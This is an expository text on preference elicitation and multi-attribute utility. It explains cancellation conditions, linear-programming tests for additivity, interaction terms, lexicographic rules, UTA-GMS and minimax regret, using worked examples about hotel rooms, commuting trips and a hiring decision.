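When we add the two lines, the same four terms appear on both sides and cancel, leaving 0 > 0, which is impossible. The contradiction arises because the guest's preference between lemon and milk depends on the drink. This violates preferential independence, but it is not a mistake by the guest.

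Other contradictions are harder to see. Suppose the secretary now records three noise levels and three locations, and the principal gives these answers:

| The principal prefers | to | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| average noise, remote | noisy, midway | (a, y) over (b, x) |
| noisy, central | quiet, remote | (b, z) over (c, y) |
| quiet, midway | average noise, central | (c, x) over (a, z) |

Each noise level and each location appears once among the preferred rooms and once among the rejected ones, so adding the three inequalities gives 0 > 0 again. Under an additive function, the answers mean that going from noisy to average noise is worth more than going from remote to midway, and that going from average noise to quiet is worth more than going from midway to central. But they also mean that the two location improvements together are worth more than the two noise improvements. An additive function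 can reproduce any two of the three answers.

A principal can give all three answers and still satisfy preferential independence. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) gives a complete ranking of nine outcomes, taken from Peter Fishburn, that contains this pattern. Applied to the rooms, the ranking always places a quieter room above a noisier one at the same location, and a more central room above a less central one at the same noise level. A three-by-three grid has 42 rankings without ties that respect such an order of levels, and additive functions can produce only 36 of them.

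The secretary would be unlikely to notice the problem by chance. Nine of the 36 pairs of rooms involve a trade-off between noise and location, and for Fishburn's ranking, only one of the 84 ways to choose three of those nine reveals the contradiction. Even if an additive function reproduces a set of answers perfectly, this may therefore be weak evidence that the principal's preferences are additive, unless the analyst chose some of the questions to test this.

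### Cancellation conditions and Scott's theorem

Both contradictions have the same structure. In each, we can list comparisons so that every attribute level occurs equally often among the preferred outcomes and among the rejected ones. A cancellation condition rules out such lists. More exactly, it forbids any list in which

- each outcome on the left is at least as good as the one on the right,
- at least one of these preferences is strict, and
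- for every attribute, the levels on the right are a rearrangement of the levels on the left.

The list can have any length and may include the same comparison more than once. The tea and coffee example has two comparisons, and the noise and location example has three.

Additive preferences satisfy every cancellation condition, because adding up the utilities in a forbidden list would give 0 > 0. Conversely, if a complete and transitive preference relation on a finite set of outcomes has no forbidden list, then an additive utility function represents it. So whenever additivity fails for such a relation, some finite list of comparisons proves it. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved the converse for judgements of probability in 1959, and in 1964 Dana Scott gave the version that most later authors use.

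The converse follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Each strict preference requires a weighted sum of the unknown utilities to be positive. By the lemma, either these requirements have a common solution or we can multiply them by non-negative numbers, not all zero, and add them up so that all the unknowns cancel. The coefficients are whole numbers, so the multipliers can be whole numbers too. A multiplier of 2 means that the comparison appears twice in the list. The argument also covers ties, which we can read in either direction, and cases where the principal has judged only some of the pairs.

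### How a linear program finds the conflict

The multipliers come from a second linear program, called the dual, which accompanies the one that minimises slack. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, use it in the following form for strict preferences, with one multiplier λ for each comparison:

- maximise the sum of the multipliers;
- for each attribute level, make the multipliers of the comparisons whose preferred outcome has that level add up to the same total as those whose rejected outcome has it;
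- keep each multiplier between 0 and 1.

If a compatible function exists, the maximum is 0. Otherwise it is positive, and the comparisons with positive multipliers can't all hold in an additive function. With a margin of δ and no normalisation, the minimum total slack equals δ times the sum of the multipliers.

For the four answers in the earlier hotel example, the dual assigns a multiplier of 1 to each of the two answers that conflict (quiet only over central only, and central with breakfast over quiet with breakfast) and 0 to the others. The secretary therefore knows which two questions to repeat. Most linear programming software reports these multipliers along with the slack, so the analyst needs no extra calculation.

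If the analyst also requires monotonicity, those constraints have their own multipliers. A positive multiplier on one of them means the conflict depends partly on the analyst's assumption about which levels are better. The conflict may arise only because the principal likes a warmer room or a higher floor than the analyst expected.

### Why a short checklist isn't enough

Testing a few conditions and then relying on additivity is risky, as an example found by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg shows. They wanted to know whether a person's judgements that one event is more likely than another must agree with some set of numerical probabilities. Their example applies equally to utility if we replace events with combinations of extras. The version below takes its four comparisons from *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) and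 applies them to a hotel room with five possible extras.

| The principal prefers | to |
|---|---|
| balcony, bath | desk, breakfast, parking |
| desk, breakfast | balcony, parking |
| desk, parking | bath, breakfast |
| breakfast, parking | desk |

The balcony and the bath each occur once on each side, and the other three extras each occur twice on each side, so no additive function can reproduce all four preferences. For any three of them, we can find positive values that work.

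These answers can belong to a ranking of all 32 combinations that satisfies preferential independence. Suppose the balcony, desk, bath, breakfast and parking are worth 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3. The two combinations in each row of the table then have equal totals of 16, 13, 11 and 8 respectively. The only other ties come from adding the same extras to both sides of one of these. If the principal ranks the combinations by total and breaks every tie in the direction that the table gives, the ranking satisfies independence but violates additivity.

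The additive assumption does little practical harm in this example. The 32 combinations make 496 pairs, and an additive function with slightly changed values (9.8, 8, 5.8, 5 and 3.1) orders 495 of them correctly. So an additive function can approximate preferences well even when they aren't additive. In the tea and coffee example, however, no additive function can get more than one of the guest's two preferences right.

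If there are fewer than five yes-or-no attributes and no ties, preferential independence guarantees an additive function. With five or more, the smallest set of comparisons that rules out an additive function can be large. The table combines results from Slinko and from Conder and Slinko.

| Attributes | Distinct comparisons the analyst may have to combine |
|---|---|
| Two, one of them with two levels | 2 |
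| Two with three levels each | 3 |
| Two with four levels each | 4 |
| Five with two levels each | 4 |
| Six with two levels each | 5 |
| Seven with two levels each | 7 or 8 |

Fishburn conjectured that with n yes-or-no attributes, where n is at least five, n − 1 distinct comparisons would always be enough to detect a non-additive ranking. Conder and Slinko refuted this with seven attributes worth 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11. As in the example with five extras, they broke a set of exact ties in an order that no additive function can follow. The resulting ranking passes every test that uses six or fewer distinct comparisons but fails one that uses seven. Fishburn also proved that the number needed never exceeds the total number of levels minus the number of attributes, plus one, which is 16 for five four-level attributes.

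There is a sufficient set of tests for each size of grid, but no finite set works for all sizes. Suppes (1972), in *Measurement*, explains that researchers had hoped for conditions like transitivity, which an analyst can check by looking at no more than three outcomes at a time, however many there are. He and Scott proved that no finite list of such conditions is sufficient for judgements about differences, and Titiev later obtained a similar result for additive functions of several attributes.

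Thirty answers have more than a billion subsets, but a single linear program can determine whether any of them contains a contradiction without checking each one separately.

### When an additive function is unique

A principal's answers may pass every test of additivity and still leave the values largely undetermined. The values are unique if all compatible functions are the same apart from the choice of zeros and unit. Strict preferences alone can't make them unique when more than one increment is unknown, because a function that satisfies a finite number of strict inequalities will still satisfy them if we change its values slightly enough.

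Indifference can determine the values because each tie gives an equation. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (Fishburn and Roberts, 1988) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness. These conditions depend on ties that yield linearly independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. *Uniqueness in Finite Measurement*, also by Fishburn and Roberts, surveys similar questions for other kinds of measurement, including subjective probability.

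With three noise levels and three locations there are four increments, and three can vary once the scale is fixed. Suppose the principal is indifferent in these cases:

- average noise and remote, or noisy and midway;
- quiet and remote, or average noise and midway;
- quiet and midway, or average noise and central.

All four increments must then be equal, and the function is unique. A further tie between (average noise, midway) and (noisy, central) would add nothing because it follows from the others. Five four-level attributes have 14 free increments, so they would need 14 independent ties. The commuter in the earlier example had seven free increments and gave one tie, so the strict preferences could only narrow the range in the remaining six dimensions.

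An analyst who wants ties can ask for them directly, for instance by lowering the price of a noisy room until the principal finds it as good as a quiet one. If the price curve has fixed breakpoints, each tie adds an equation but no new unknowns. If every price has its own unknown utility, each new price adds an unknown along with the equation, so the tie may not help.

As with the cups of coffee, "equally good" may only mean that the principal can't tell the difference, so treating the answer as an exact equation makes the result look more precise than the answer was. Allowing a small difference in either direction is safer, but then the function is no longer unique.

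### Letting attributes interact

Sometimes the analyst can remove an interaction by redefining the attributes. For example, tea with lemon, tea with milk, coffee with lemon and coffee with milk can become four levels of a single attribute, "drink". The utility function then has a separate value for each drink and remains additive across drink and the other attributes, such as price and cake.

Generalised additive independence extends this idea to groups of attributes that overlap. The utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on one group:

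u(a) = u₁(a on group 1) + u₂(a on group 2) + …

Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, illustrate it with a meal. The diner chooses beef or fish, red or white wine, and lemon or mustard. The diner prefers beef to fish when the meal comes with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef when it comes with white wine and lemon. No additive function allows both. Two tables, one for the main course with the wine and one for the main course with the condiment, reproduce the diner's whole ranking:

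| Main course and wine | Value | Main course and condiment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| beef, red | 5 | beef, mustard | 7 |
| beef, white | 2 | beef, lemon | 3 |
| fish, red | 1 | fish, mustard | 2 |
| fish, white | 4 | fish, lemon | 5 |

Beef with red wine and mustard gets 5 + 7 = 12, the highest total. Fish with white wine and lemon gets 9, and fish with red wine and mustard comes last with 3.

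The diner's answers could still refute this function. It implies that once the main course is fixed, the preference between the wines doesn't depend on the condiment. The cancellation test works as before, except that combinations of levels within each group must now balance, as well as single levels.

The utilities in the tables enter the total linearly, so the analyst can fit them to comparisons with the same kind of linear program. Bigot and colleagues include every group up to a chosen size, so the analyst doesn't need to know the groups in advance. They show that, for a fixed maximum size, the number of unknowns grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. That can still be far too many unknowns to estimate from one person's thirty answers.

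### What interactions cost

An additive function of five attributes with four levels each has 15 increments. Each pair of attributes can add 3 × 3 = 9 interaction terms, so the ten pairs can add 90.

| Terms included | New unknowns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 15 | 15 |
| All pairs | 90 | 105 |
| All groups of three | 270 | 375 |
| All groups of four | 405 | 780 |
| All five attributes together | 243 | 1,023 |

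The model in the last row is as flexible as assigning a separate utility to every outcome. Thirty answers constrain 15 unknowns only loosely, and with 105 unknowns they would leave most trade-offs undecided. The conflict that the dual identifies usually involves only a few attributes, so it makes sense to model interactions among those first. Adding all the interaction terms for one pair of attributes raises the number of unknowns from 15 to 24, while adding a bonus or penalty for one combination of levels raises it to 16.

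### Adding only the terms the answers require

Gilbert and colleagues automate this search for yes-or-no attributes. Their function has the form

f(A) = sum of u(S) over the chosen groups S whose attributes are all present in A.

In one example, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and having the first three together carries a penalty of 10. This utility function needs five numbers, compared with 14 for one that has a number for every group of one to three attributes.

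The algorithm starts with no groups and solves the dual program. If the answers conflict, it looks for groups that don't balance in the conflicting comparisons, because only those can resolve the conflict. It adds one of these groups and solves the program again, trying each candidate in turn. Among the functions that reproduce all the answers, it keeps those whose largest group is smallest and, among these, the ones with the fewest groups.

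In the hotel example, the person prefers a hotel that is only quiet to one that is only central, but prefers central with breakfast to quiet with breakfast. The group "central and breakfast" occurs once on the preferred side, and "quiet and breakfast" occurs once on the rejected side. Breakfast might make a central location more valuable or quiet less valuable, and either interaction could resolve the conflict.

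The rule of simplicity is a poor way to choose between these explanations, because the result depends on how the secretary labels an attribute. For the principal's four answers, the simplest functions have three terms, and all of them include "central and breakfast". An explanation that uses "quiet and breakfast" instead needs four terms. But if the secretary records whether a room is noisy rather than quiet, a function with a term for "noisy and breakfast" also needs only three, even though the rooms and the answers are the same.

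More than one simplest function may fit the answers, so Gilbert and colleagues predict a preference only when it holds in all of them, for every set of values that reproduces the answers. In practice, they combine the groups from all the simplest functions into one larger function and predict from that. Any prediction from the larger function also holds in each of the simplest functions, but the larger function misses some predictions on which they all agree.

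Suppose a guest prefers a hotel with a gym, a bar and live music to one with only parking. The guest also prefers parking alone to no facilities, and no facilities to a bar with live music. The bar and the music together must have a negative value, but the answers don't show which of them the guest dislikes. One of the two simplest functions gives the bar a negative value and the music a value of zero, and the other does the reverse. Both predict that the guest prefers a gym alone to a bar alone. The combined function doesn't predict this, since under it the gym could be worth 3, the bar 5 and the music −6.

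Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on simulated principals with five yes-or-no attributes. Each principal placed up to 25 of the 32 possible outcomes in ordered categories, which gave the method a preference between any two outcomes in different categories. Some principals had two interactions among their attributes and others had eight. The researchers compared the method with a single solution of the slack-minimising linear program and with a support vector machine, a machine-learning technique for sorting examples into two classes.

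The cautious method made fewer predictions than either alternative, and a larger share of them were correct. Its advantage was clearest after about 15 placements and was greater for principals with more interactions. It was also more accurate than the alternatives when the algorithm had to discover the interacting groups, with results close to those when it was given the true groups.

But the comparison favours the cautious method, because it could abstain on hard questions, while the linear program made a prediction unless two utilities were exactly equal. A fairer test would let the other methods abstain when two utilities are close, and compare all the methods at the same number of predictions. The simulated principals had also judged most of the possible outcomes by the end, which a real principal with many attributes could never do.

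Another limitation is that the simulated principals made no mistakes. The algorithm keeps adding groups until it reproduces every answer, so it would model a real person's mistake as an interaction unless the analyst had first repeated the conflicting questions.

### People who don't make trade-offs

Under a lexicographic rule, the principal compares two outcomes on the most important attribute and looks at the next most important only if the outcomes tie. No improvement on a less important attribute can make up for a loss on a more important one.

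Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, looked for such rules in the ratings that 69 MBA students gave to 16 hypothetical laptops, which differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. Besides the standard rule, they allowed two variations. A person might treat some levels as tied, such as Dell and Compaq, or might rank individual levels instead of whole attributes. One student put every Dell above every other laptop, then looked at price, and only then preferred Compaq to an unbranded machine.

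| Rule assigned | Students | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with trade-offs | 23 | 0.94 |
| Standard lexicographic | 14 | 0.80 |
| Lexicographic with tied levels | 28 | 0.88 |
| Lexicographic by level | 3 | 0.89 |
| Lexicographic by level, with tied levels | 1 | 0.95 |

Some kind of lexicographic rule was adequate for 46 students, or two-thirds, but the standard lexicographic rule was adequate for only one in five. For those 46, the lexicographic rules also predicted the ranking of laptops left out of the fit about as well as the linear function did. The average τ was 0.78 for the lexicographic rules and 0.77 for the linear function. Kohli and Jedidi cite a study of smartphones that also found lexicographic rules in about two-thirds of its participants.

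The two-thirds figure probably overstates how many students refused to make trade-offs. Kohli and Jedidi assigned the linear function to a student only if it fitted significantly better than the most flexible lexicographic rule. With 16 laptops per student, a modest difference in fit could easily fail to reach significance, and the student would then count as lexicographic. The result shows only that two-thirds of the students gave answers that didn't clearly require trade-offs.

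An additive utility function can represent lexicographic preferences when each attribute has finitely many levels. Kohli and Jedidi prove that a linear function represents the standard lexicographic rule exactly when, for every attribute, the smallest step between levels is worth more than the full ranges of all the less important attributes put together. For five yes-or-no attributes, the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, and so do 100, 40, 15, 5 and 1, which give the same ranking. The ratio between two weights therefore doesn't measure how much of one attribute the principal would give up for another. With two or more continuous attributes, no utility function, additive or not, can represent the rule.

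These preferences can still look non-additive if the margin δ is too large. Five answers, each placing one attribute above all the less important ones together (and the least important above nothing), force the weights to be at least 16δ, 8δ, 4δ, 2δ and δ. These minimums add up to 31δ, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the margin can't exceed about 0.032. With δ = 0.05, the linear program would return positive slack even though an additive function fits perfectly.

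Without a margin, the opposite problem arises. When Kohli and Jedidi applied LINMAP to simulated lexicographic preferences, it usually gave a positive weight to only one attribute, and never to more than two. LINMAP doesn't require a minimum gap for each comparison, so it can put all the weight on the most important attribute and treat any comparison that attribute doesn't decide as a tie, without penalty.

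The analyst needs another test for lexicographic preferences, because a principal who has them passes every cancellation test. These preferences matter most when the function has to value levels the principal hasn't judged. If the secretary fits a straight line between €120 and €160, the function implies that a quieter room is worth a small enough increase in price. A principal who always looks at price first would refuse to pay even one extra euro. The secretary can check for this by asking about a room that costs €1 more and is better in every other respect.

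## Deciding when many utility functions fit

When an additive function reproduces every answer, other functions usually do too, and they may lead to different choices. In the commuting example, the first solution of the linear program gave price, time and comfort weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A second function in the published analysis, with weights of 0.506, 0.342 and 0.152, reproduces the commuter's ranking equally well.

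Suppose someone has to book one of two trips that the commuter has never judged. Both cost 30, the worst price on the scale. The seated ride takes 40 minutes with a guaranteed seat, and the fast ride takes 10 minutes with no seat. Each trip has the best level of one attribute and the worst level of the other two, so its utility is the weight of that one attribute.

| Trip | First function | Second function |
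|---|---|---|
| Seated ride | 0.40 | 0.152 |
| Fast ride | 0.10 | 0.342 |

### Choosing one function

The second function comes from post-optimality analysis, in which the analyst finds one solution with the least slack and then explores the others. UTASTAR holds the total slack at its minimum, or just above it, and maximises the weight of each attribute in turn. For the commuter, this produces three extreme functions.

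| Weight maximised | Price | Time | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.938 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Time | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0.531 | 0.038 | 0.431 |
| Average of the three | 0.506 | 0.342 | 0.152 |

An average of compatible utility functions also fits the ranking, because the compatible set is convex. The original UTA method minimises each weight as well as maximising it, which shows how loosely the answers constrain it. The weight of price can be anything from 0.05 to 0.94, time from 0 to 0.95, and comfort from 0 to 0.43.

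Averaging the extreme solutions assumes that they surround the set evenly, but they may not. The result can even depend on the software, because several solutions can reach the same extreme and the software may return any of them. For example, the weight of time reaches 0.95 whether most of the benefit comes from shortening the journey from 20 minutes to 10 or from 30 minutes to 20. The published average uses a solution of the first kind and gives both Metros a utility of 0.52. Using a solution of the second kind leaves the average weights unchanged but raises the Metros' utility to 0.81.

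Another rule, from Beuthe and Scannella, is to maximise the margin. This assumes that the commuter's closest neighbours in the ranking are as far apart as the model allows. Their variant maximises the margin plus the smallest increment in any marginal function, to discourage flat stretches in the curves. For the commuter, the best value for that increment is zero, so both versions return the same function.

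A third rule, used in the ACUTA method, picks the analytic centre of the compatible set. Each inequality in the program has a slack, which is the amount by which a judgement's utility difference exceeds δ or an increment exceeds zero. The analytic centre is the unique solution that maximises the product of these slacks. The product is zero if any slack is zero, so the solution stays away from every boundary. With δ = 0.05, the commuter's weights are about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and no part of any curve is flat. But each inequality counts separately, so entering the same judgement twice moves the centre even though the repeat rules out no functions.

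| Rule | Price | Time | Comfort | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution found | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Seated |
| Average of extremes | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | Fast |
| Largest margin | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | Fast |
| Analytic centre | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Fast |

We learn little about the commuter from the fact that three of the four rules favour the fast ride, since all four start from the same ranking and differ only in what they add to it. Greco and colleagues object that choosing a representative function is arbitrary unless the principal does it, and that most principals would find it hard to choose by looking at marginal functions.

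### Keeping the whole compatible set

Their own method, UTA-GMS, keeps every compatible function. For any two outcomes a and b, it solves two linear programs over the compatible set:

- minimise U(a) − U(b);
- maximise U(a) − U(b).

If the minimum is at least 0, a is at least as good as b under every compatible function, and the preference is necessary. If the maximum is at least 0, a is at least as good as b under at least one compatible function, and the preference is possible. The table shows the results of both programs for the commuter, with the same breakpoints and margin as before.

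| a | b | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 6, 20 minutes, no seat | Price 30, 20 minutes, certain seat | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Seated ride | Fast ride | −0.95 | 0.39 |

The first preference is necessary, although neither trip dominates the other. The commuter ranked the bus above the taxi, so lowering the price from 30 to 6 must be worth more than a guaranteed seat and saving ten minutes combined, and therefore more than the seat alone. Either preference is possible between the seated ride and the fast ride.

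Several logical properties follow from the definitions:

- If any function fits, every necessary preference is also possible.
- For any a and b, either a is necessarily at least as good as b, or b is possibly at least as good as a.
- Necessary preference is transitive, but it leaves some pairs undecided.
- Possible preference covers every pair in at least one direction, but it need not be transitive.

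The commuter's trips illustrate the last property. The taxi is possibly better than the fast ride, because it is better under the first function. The fast ride is possibly better than the bus, because the function that maximises the weight of time gives the fast ride 0.95 and the bus 0.05. But the taxi can't be better than the bus, because the commuter ranked the bus above the taxi.

The minimum for a and b is the negative of the maximum for b and a, so one program per ordered pair is enough. Fifteen outcomes need 210 small programs.

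Before the principal answers anything, the only necessary preferences are those implied by dominance. Each new judgement can only remove functions from the compatible set, so the minima never fall and the maxima never rise. Judgements can therefore add necessary preferences and eliminate possible ones. A comparison adds at least one necessary preference if neither dominance nor earlier answers already imply it, though Greco and colleagues mention only the dominance condition. A single informative answer can narrow the range of weights considerably. If the commuter preferred the seated ride to the fast one, the maximum weight of time would fall from 0.95 to 0.28, and the minimum weight of price would rise from 0.05 to 0.38.

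Whether a preference is necessary depends on the assumptions that define the compatible set. At δ = 1/3, only one function fits the commuter's ranking, so every preference it implies counts as necessary. Both Metros are necessarily better than the shared taxi described earlier if the marginal functions are straight lines, but not if they have breakpoints. Greco and colleagues use an arbitrarily small margin and allow any non-decreasing curve, which yields fewer conclusions but makes them depend less on the analyst's choices.

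### Hiring a sales manager

Greco and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional firm that makes agricultural tools and is hiring an international sales manager. A recruitment agency has scored the candidates from 0 to 100 on sales management experience, international experience and human qualities. The chief executive has sat in on four interviews and ranks Ferret and Frechet equal first, Fourny third and Fleichman last.

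| Candidate | Sales | International | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 |
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 |
| Calvet | 26 | 40 | 44 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 |
| El Mrabat | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Fleichman | 7 | 55 | 12 |

Of the chief executive's judgements, only the tie between Ferret and Frechet and the preference for Fourny over Fleichman add information beyond dominance. Ranking Ferret above Fourny and Fleichman adds nothing, because Ferret already dominates both. The preference for Fourny over Fleichman also implies that Calvet is necessarily better than Fleichman, since Calvet dominates Fourny. The chief executive never compared Calvet with Fleichman, and Calvet has less international experience.

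The chief executive then adds two candidates whose interviews he missed. He now ranks Ferret and Frechet in a tie for first, followed by Martin, Fourny, El Mrabat and Fleichman. Greco and colleagues report that no additive function fits this ranking, because the tie between Ferret and Frechet conflicts with the preference for Fourny over El Mrabat. He therefore removes El Mrabat, about whom he is less sure, from the ranking.

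The published scores don't support that diagnosis. Suppose sales experience contributes 0.05 at 18, 0.10 at 25 and 0.20 from 35 upwards. International experience contributes nothing up to 55 and 0.30 from 62. Human qualities contribute nothing up to 14, then 0.30 at 25, 0.40 at 73 and 0.50 from 88. Ferret and Frechet then both get 0.80, Martin 0.40, Fourny 0.10, El Mrabat 0.05 and Fleichman 0, matching the chief executive's order. The article mentions 17 candidates but its table lists 15, so a misprint in the data may explain the discrepancy. This example doesn't demonstrate the procedure for finding conflicts, although the procedure is sound.

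Some conclusions from the ranking without El Mrabat follow from the judgements the chief executive is sure of. Others also rely on his less certain judgement of Martin. That judgement makes Martin necessarily better than Psorgos, whom Fourny dominates.

The chief executive's answers don't determine which manager to choose. Varlot scores 62 for sales experience and 0 for human qualities, and Petron scores 100 for human qualities but only 6 and 15 on the other two attributes. Varlot is the best candidate if nearly all the utility comes from raising sales experience from 35 to 62, and Petron is the best if it comes from raising human qualities from 88 to 100. Both utility functions fit the answers, because no candidate the chief executive ranked scores that high on either attribute.

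### Minimax regret

When no outcome is necessarily best, the analyst can choose the one that would be least bad if the wrong utility function turned out to be true. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision d under a utility function u as

R(d, u) = max u(d′) − u(d)

where the maximum is over all available decisions d′. The maximum regret of d is its largest regret under any utility function still considered possible. The minimax-regret decision is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

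Suppose first that only the two functions from the start of the section are possible.

| Choice | Regret under first function | Regret under second function | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated ride | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fast ride | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The rule picks the seated ride. But if every function in the compatible set is possible, the seated ride's maximum regret is 0.95 and the fast ride's is 0.39, so the rule picks the fast ride. The seated ride's maximum regret then comes from a function that gives time a weight of 0.95 and comfort no weight. The rule doesn't account for how plausible such a function is.

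For a short list of outcomes, finding the maximum regret needs no new calculation. The linear programs that test whether b is possibly preferred to a already give the maximum of U(b) − U(a) over the utility functions that fit. The maximum regret of a is the largest of these values across all the alternatives b. An outcome with a maximum regret of 0 is necessarily at least as good as all the others.

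Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman used minimax regret for uncertain utilities in an early paper, *UCP-Networks* (2001). They noted that earlier methods looked for an option that was best under every permitted set of weights, whereas minimax regret supports a decision even when no such option exists. They considered it reasonable when the analyst has no information about how likely the different utility functions are.

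Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, applied this criterion to products that a customer can configure. Logical rules determine which combinations of features are feasible, and there may be far too many to compare in pairs. The researchers used mixed-integer programs and kept the number of unknowns manageable by assuming a generalised additive utility function. They describe the criterion as protection against an adversary who chooses the customer's utility function from all those consistent with what the analyst knows. They also note that finding a near-optimal decision often takes only a fraction of the information needed to find the optimal one.

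Minimax regret sometimes selects a compromise that is not the best option under any of the possible utility functions. For example, the commuter might have a third choice, a ride that costs 23, takes 40 minutes and has no seat. Its utility is 0.25 under the first function and 0.195 under the second. If only those two functions are possible, the third ride is not the best under either, but its maximum regret is 0.15, the lowest of the three.

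Ha and Haddawy call an option "potentially optimal" if it is best under at least one permitted utility function, and they suggest discarding the rest. That would discard the third ride, which has the lowest maximum regret. Comparing outcomes in pairs wouldn't eliminate it, because for each rival, some permitted function ranks the third ride higher. The analyst has to check whether a single permitted function ranks it above all its rivals.

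The compromise makes sense if the commuter would mind a large loss much more than two small ones. Otherwise it is hard to defend, because choosing the seated ride with 61 per cent probability and the fast ride with 39 per cent gives an expected regret of about 0.12 under either function, less than the third ride's 0.15.

Regret also depends on how the utility functions are scaled, because it compares utility differences across them. If we scale both functions so that a guaranteed seat is worth 1, instead of setting the full range of utility to 1, they still represent the same preferences, but the seated ride's regret becomes 0.19/0.152, or 1.25, and the fast ride's becomes 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Between those two rides, minimax regret now picks the fast one. The commuter's ranking gives no reason to prefer either scale.

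### Expected utility under a posterior

If an analyst can judge how plausible each utility function is, they can average over the functions. They combine their prior beliefs with the principal's answers to get a posterior, which is a probability distribution over utility functions. An outcome's expected utility is the average of its utilities under these functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

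If the two functions for the commuter are equally likely, the seated ride has an expected utility of 0.276 and the fast ride 0.221. The seated ride is the better choice as long as the first function has a probability above 39 per cent. The third ride is never the best choice. Expected utility also depends on the scale. If the value of a certain seat is 1 under both functions, the threshold rises from 39 to 62 per cent.

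For a single decision, averaging over the posterior gives the same choice as using the average utility function. This justifies averaging compatible functions, but only if the weights are probabilities. Taking the mean of three extreme functions amounts to giving each a probability of one third and all others zero.

A uniform distribution over the compatible set depends on how the analyst describes the set, so it isn't neutral. In the hotel example, the value of quiet, x, lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If every point in the triangle of compatible functions is equally likely, the average value of x is 0.444, because the triangle is wider at higher values of x. If every value of x is equally likely, the average is 0.417. Suppose the secretary can book a quiet room with no other advantages or take a gamble with a 43 per cent chance of the best room and a 57 per cent chance of the worst. The quiet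 room has the higher expected utility under the first distribution, but the gamble does under the second.

*Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements* (Kadziński and Tervonen, 2013) combines probabilities with the necessary and possible relations. It calculates how probable each possible preference is and considers the best and worst ranks each outcome can reach. The probabilities distinguish a preference that holds under almost every compatible function, even if it is not necessary, from one that holds under only a few. They depend on the distribution over the compatible functions. The paper applies the method to ranking 20 European countries by the quality of their universities, measured on four attributes.

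### Preference-robust choice

Preference-robust optimisation also uses the worst case, but usually measured in utility instead of regret. The analyst defines an ambiguity set of all the utility functions considered plausible, then chooses the outcome whose lowest utility over that set is highest. If only the two functions for the commuter are possible, the seated ride's lowest utility is 0.152 and the fast ride's is 0.10, so the rule selects the seated ride. Over the whole compatible set, both trips can have a utility of 0, so the rule can't separate them.

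Assumptions about the shape of the utility function matter a great deal because they help narrow the set of functions that fit. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, requires marginal functions to be non-decreasing, normalised and concave, and limits how steep they can be. The principal's answers add further constraints. The method first finds the worst-case marginal functions in the ambiguity set, then chooses the weights of experts, attributes and alternatives, allowing for uncertainty about how the experts and attributes rank in importance.

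Wang demonstrates the method by choosing an emergency supplier during the rainstorm disaster in Zhengzhou, China. The analysis also shows that using straight segments in place of smooth curves adds no error to the first stage if the true marginal functions are concave and the answers are of common kinds, including comparisons of lotteries. This result doesn't cover a principal whose preferences aren't concave.

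Assuming that utility is concave strongly affects the commuter's choice. Under this assumption, each further step in price, time or comfort adds no more utility than the step before it, with the four comfort levels treated as evenly spaced.

| Marginal functions | Lowest value of seated minus fast | Highest value of seated minus fast |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing | −0.95 | 0.39 |
| Non-decreasing and concave | −0.71 | 0.007 |

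The seated ride can now be better than the fast ride by at most 0.007 but worse by as much as 0.71. The fast ride's lowest possible utility rises to 0.056, while the seated ride's stays at 0. Minimax regret and worst-case utility therefore both favour the fast ride. But the commuter has said nothing new, and the assumption of diminishing returns may be wrong. Someone who cares only about being sure of a seat gains nothing from a better chance of one until it becomes certain, and then gains a great deal.

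### Caution and indecision

The more utility functions the analyst allows, the fewer decisions the analysis supports. In *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements*, Spliet and Tervonen (2014) examined what comparisons of whole outcomes imply when marginal functions can take any non-decreasing shape. They concluded that such analyses are "unlikely to be useful by themselves for decision support". In the hiring example, too, the final ranking still allowed either Varlot or Petron to be the best candidate.

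Necessary preference still lets the analyst discard any outcome that is necessarily worse than another available one, without committing to a particular utility function, provided the additive form and the answers are right. Choosing among the remaining outcomes is harder. Using a single representative function hides the disagreement among the functions that fit, while refusing to choose treats a difference of 0.007 the same as one of 0.39.

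Maximum regret better indicates whether the disagreement matters. If it is small on every scale that seems reasonable, the choice is unlikely to be much worse for the principal than the best option. If it is large, the analyst can ask the principal another question.

It may be simpler to offer the principal more than one outcome. If a commuter is shown both rides and chooses without error, they take the one they prefer, so the regret is zero under either function. Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the principal to choose from.

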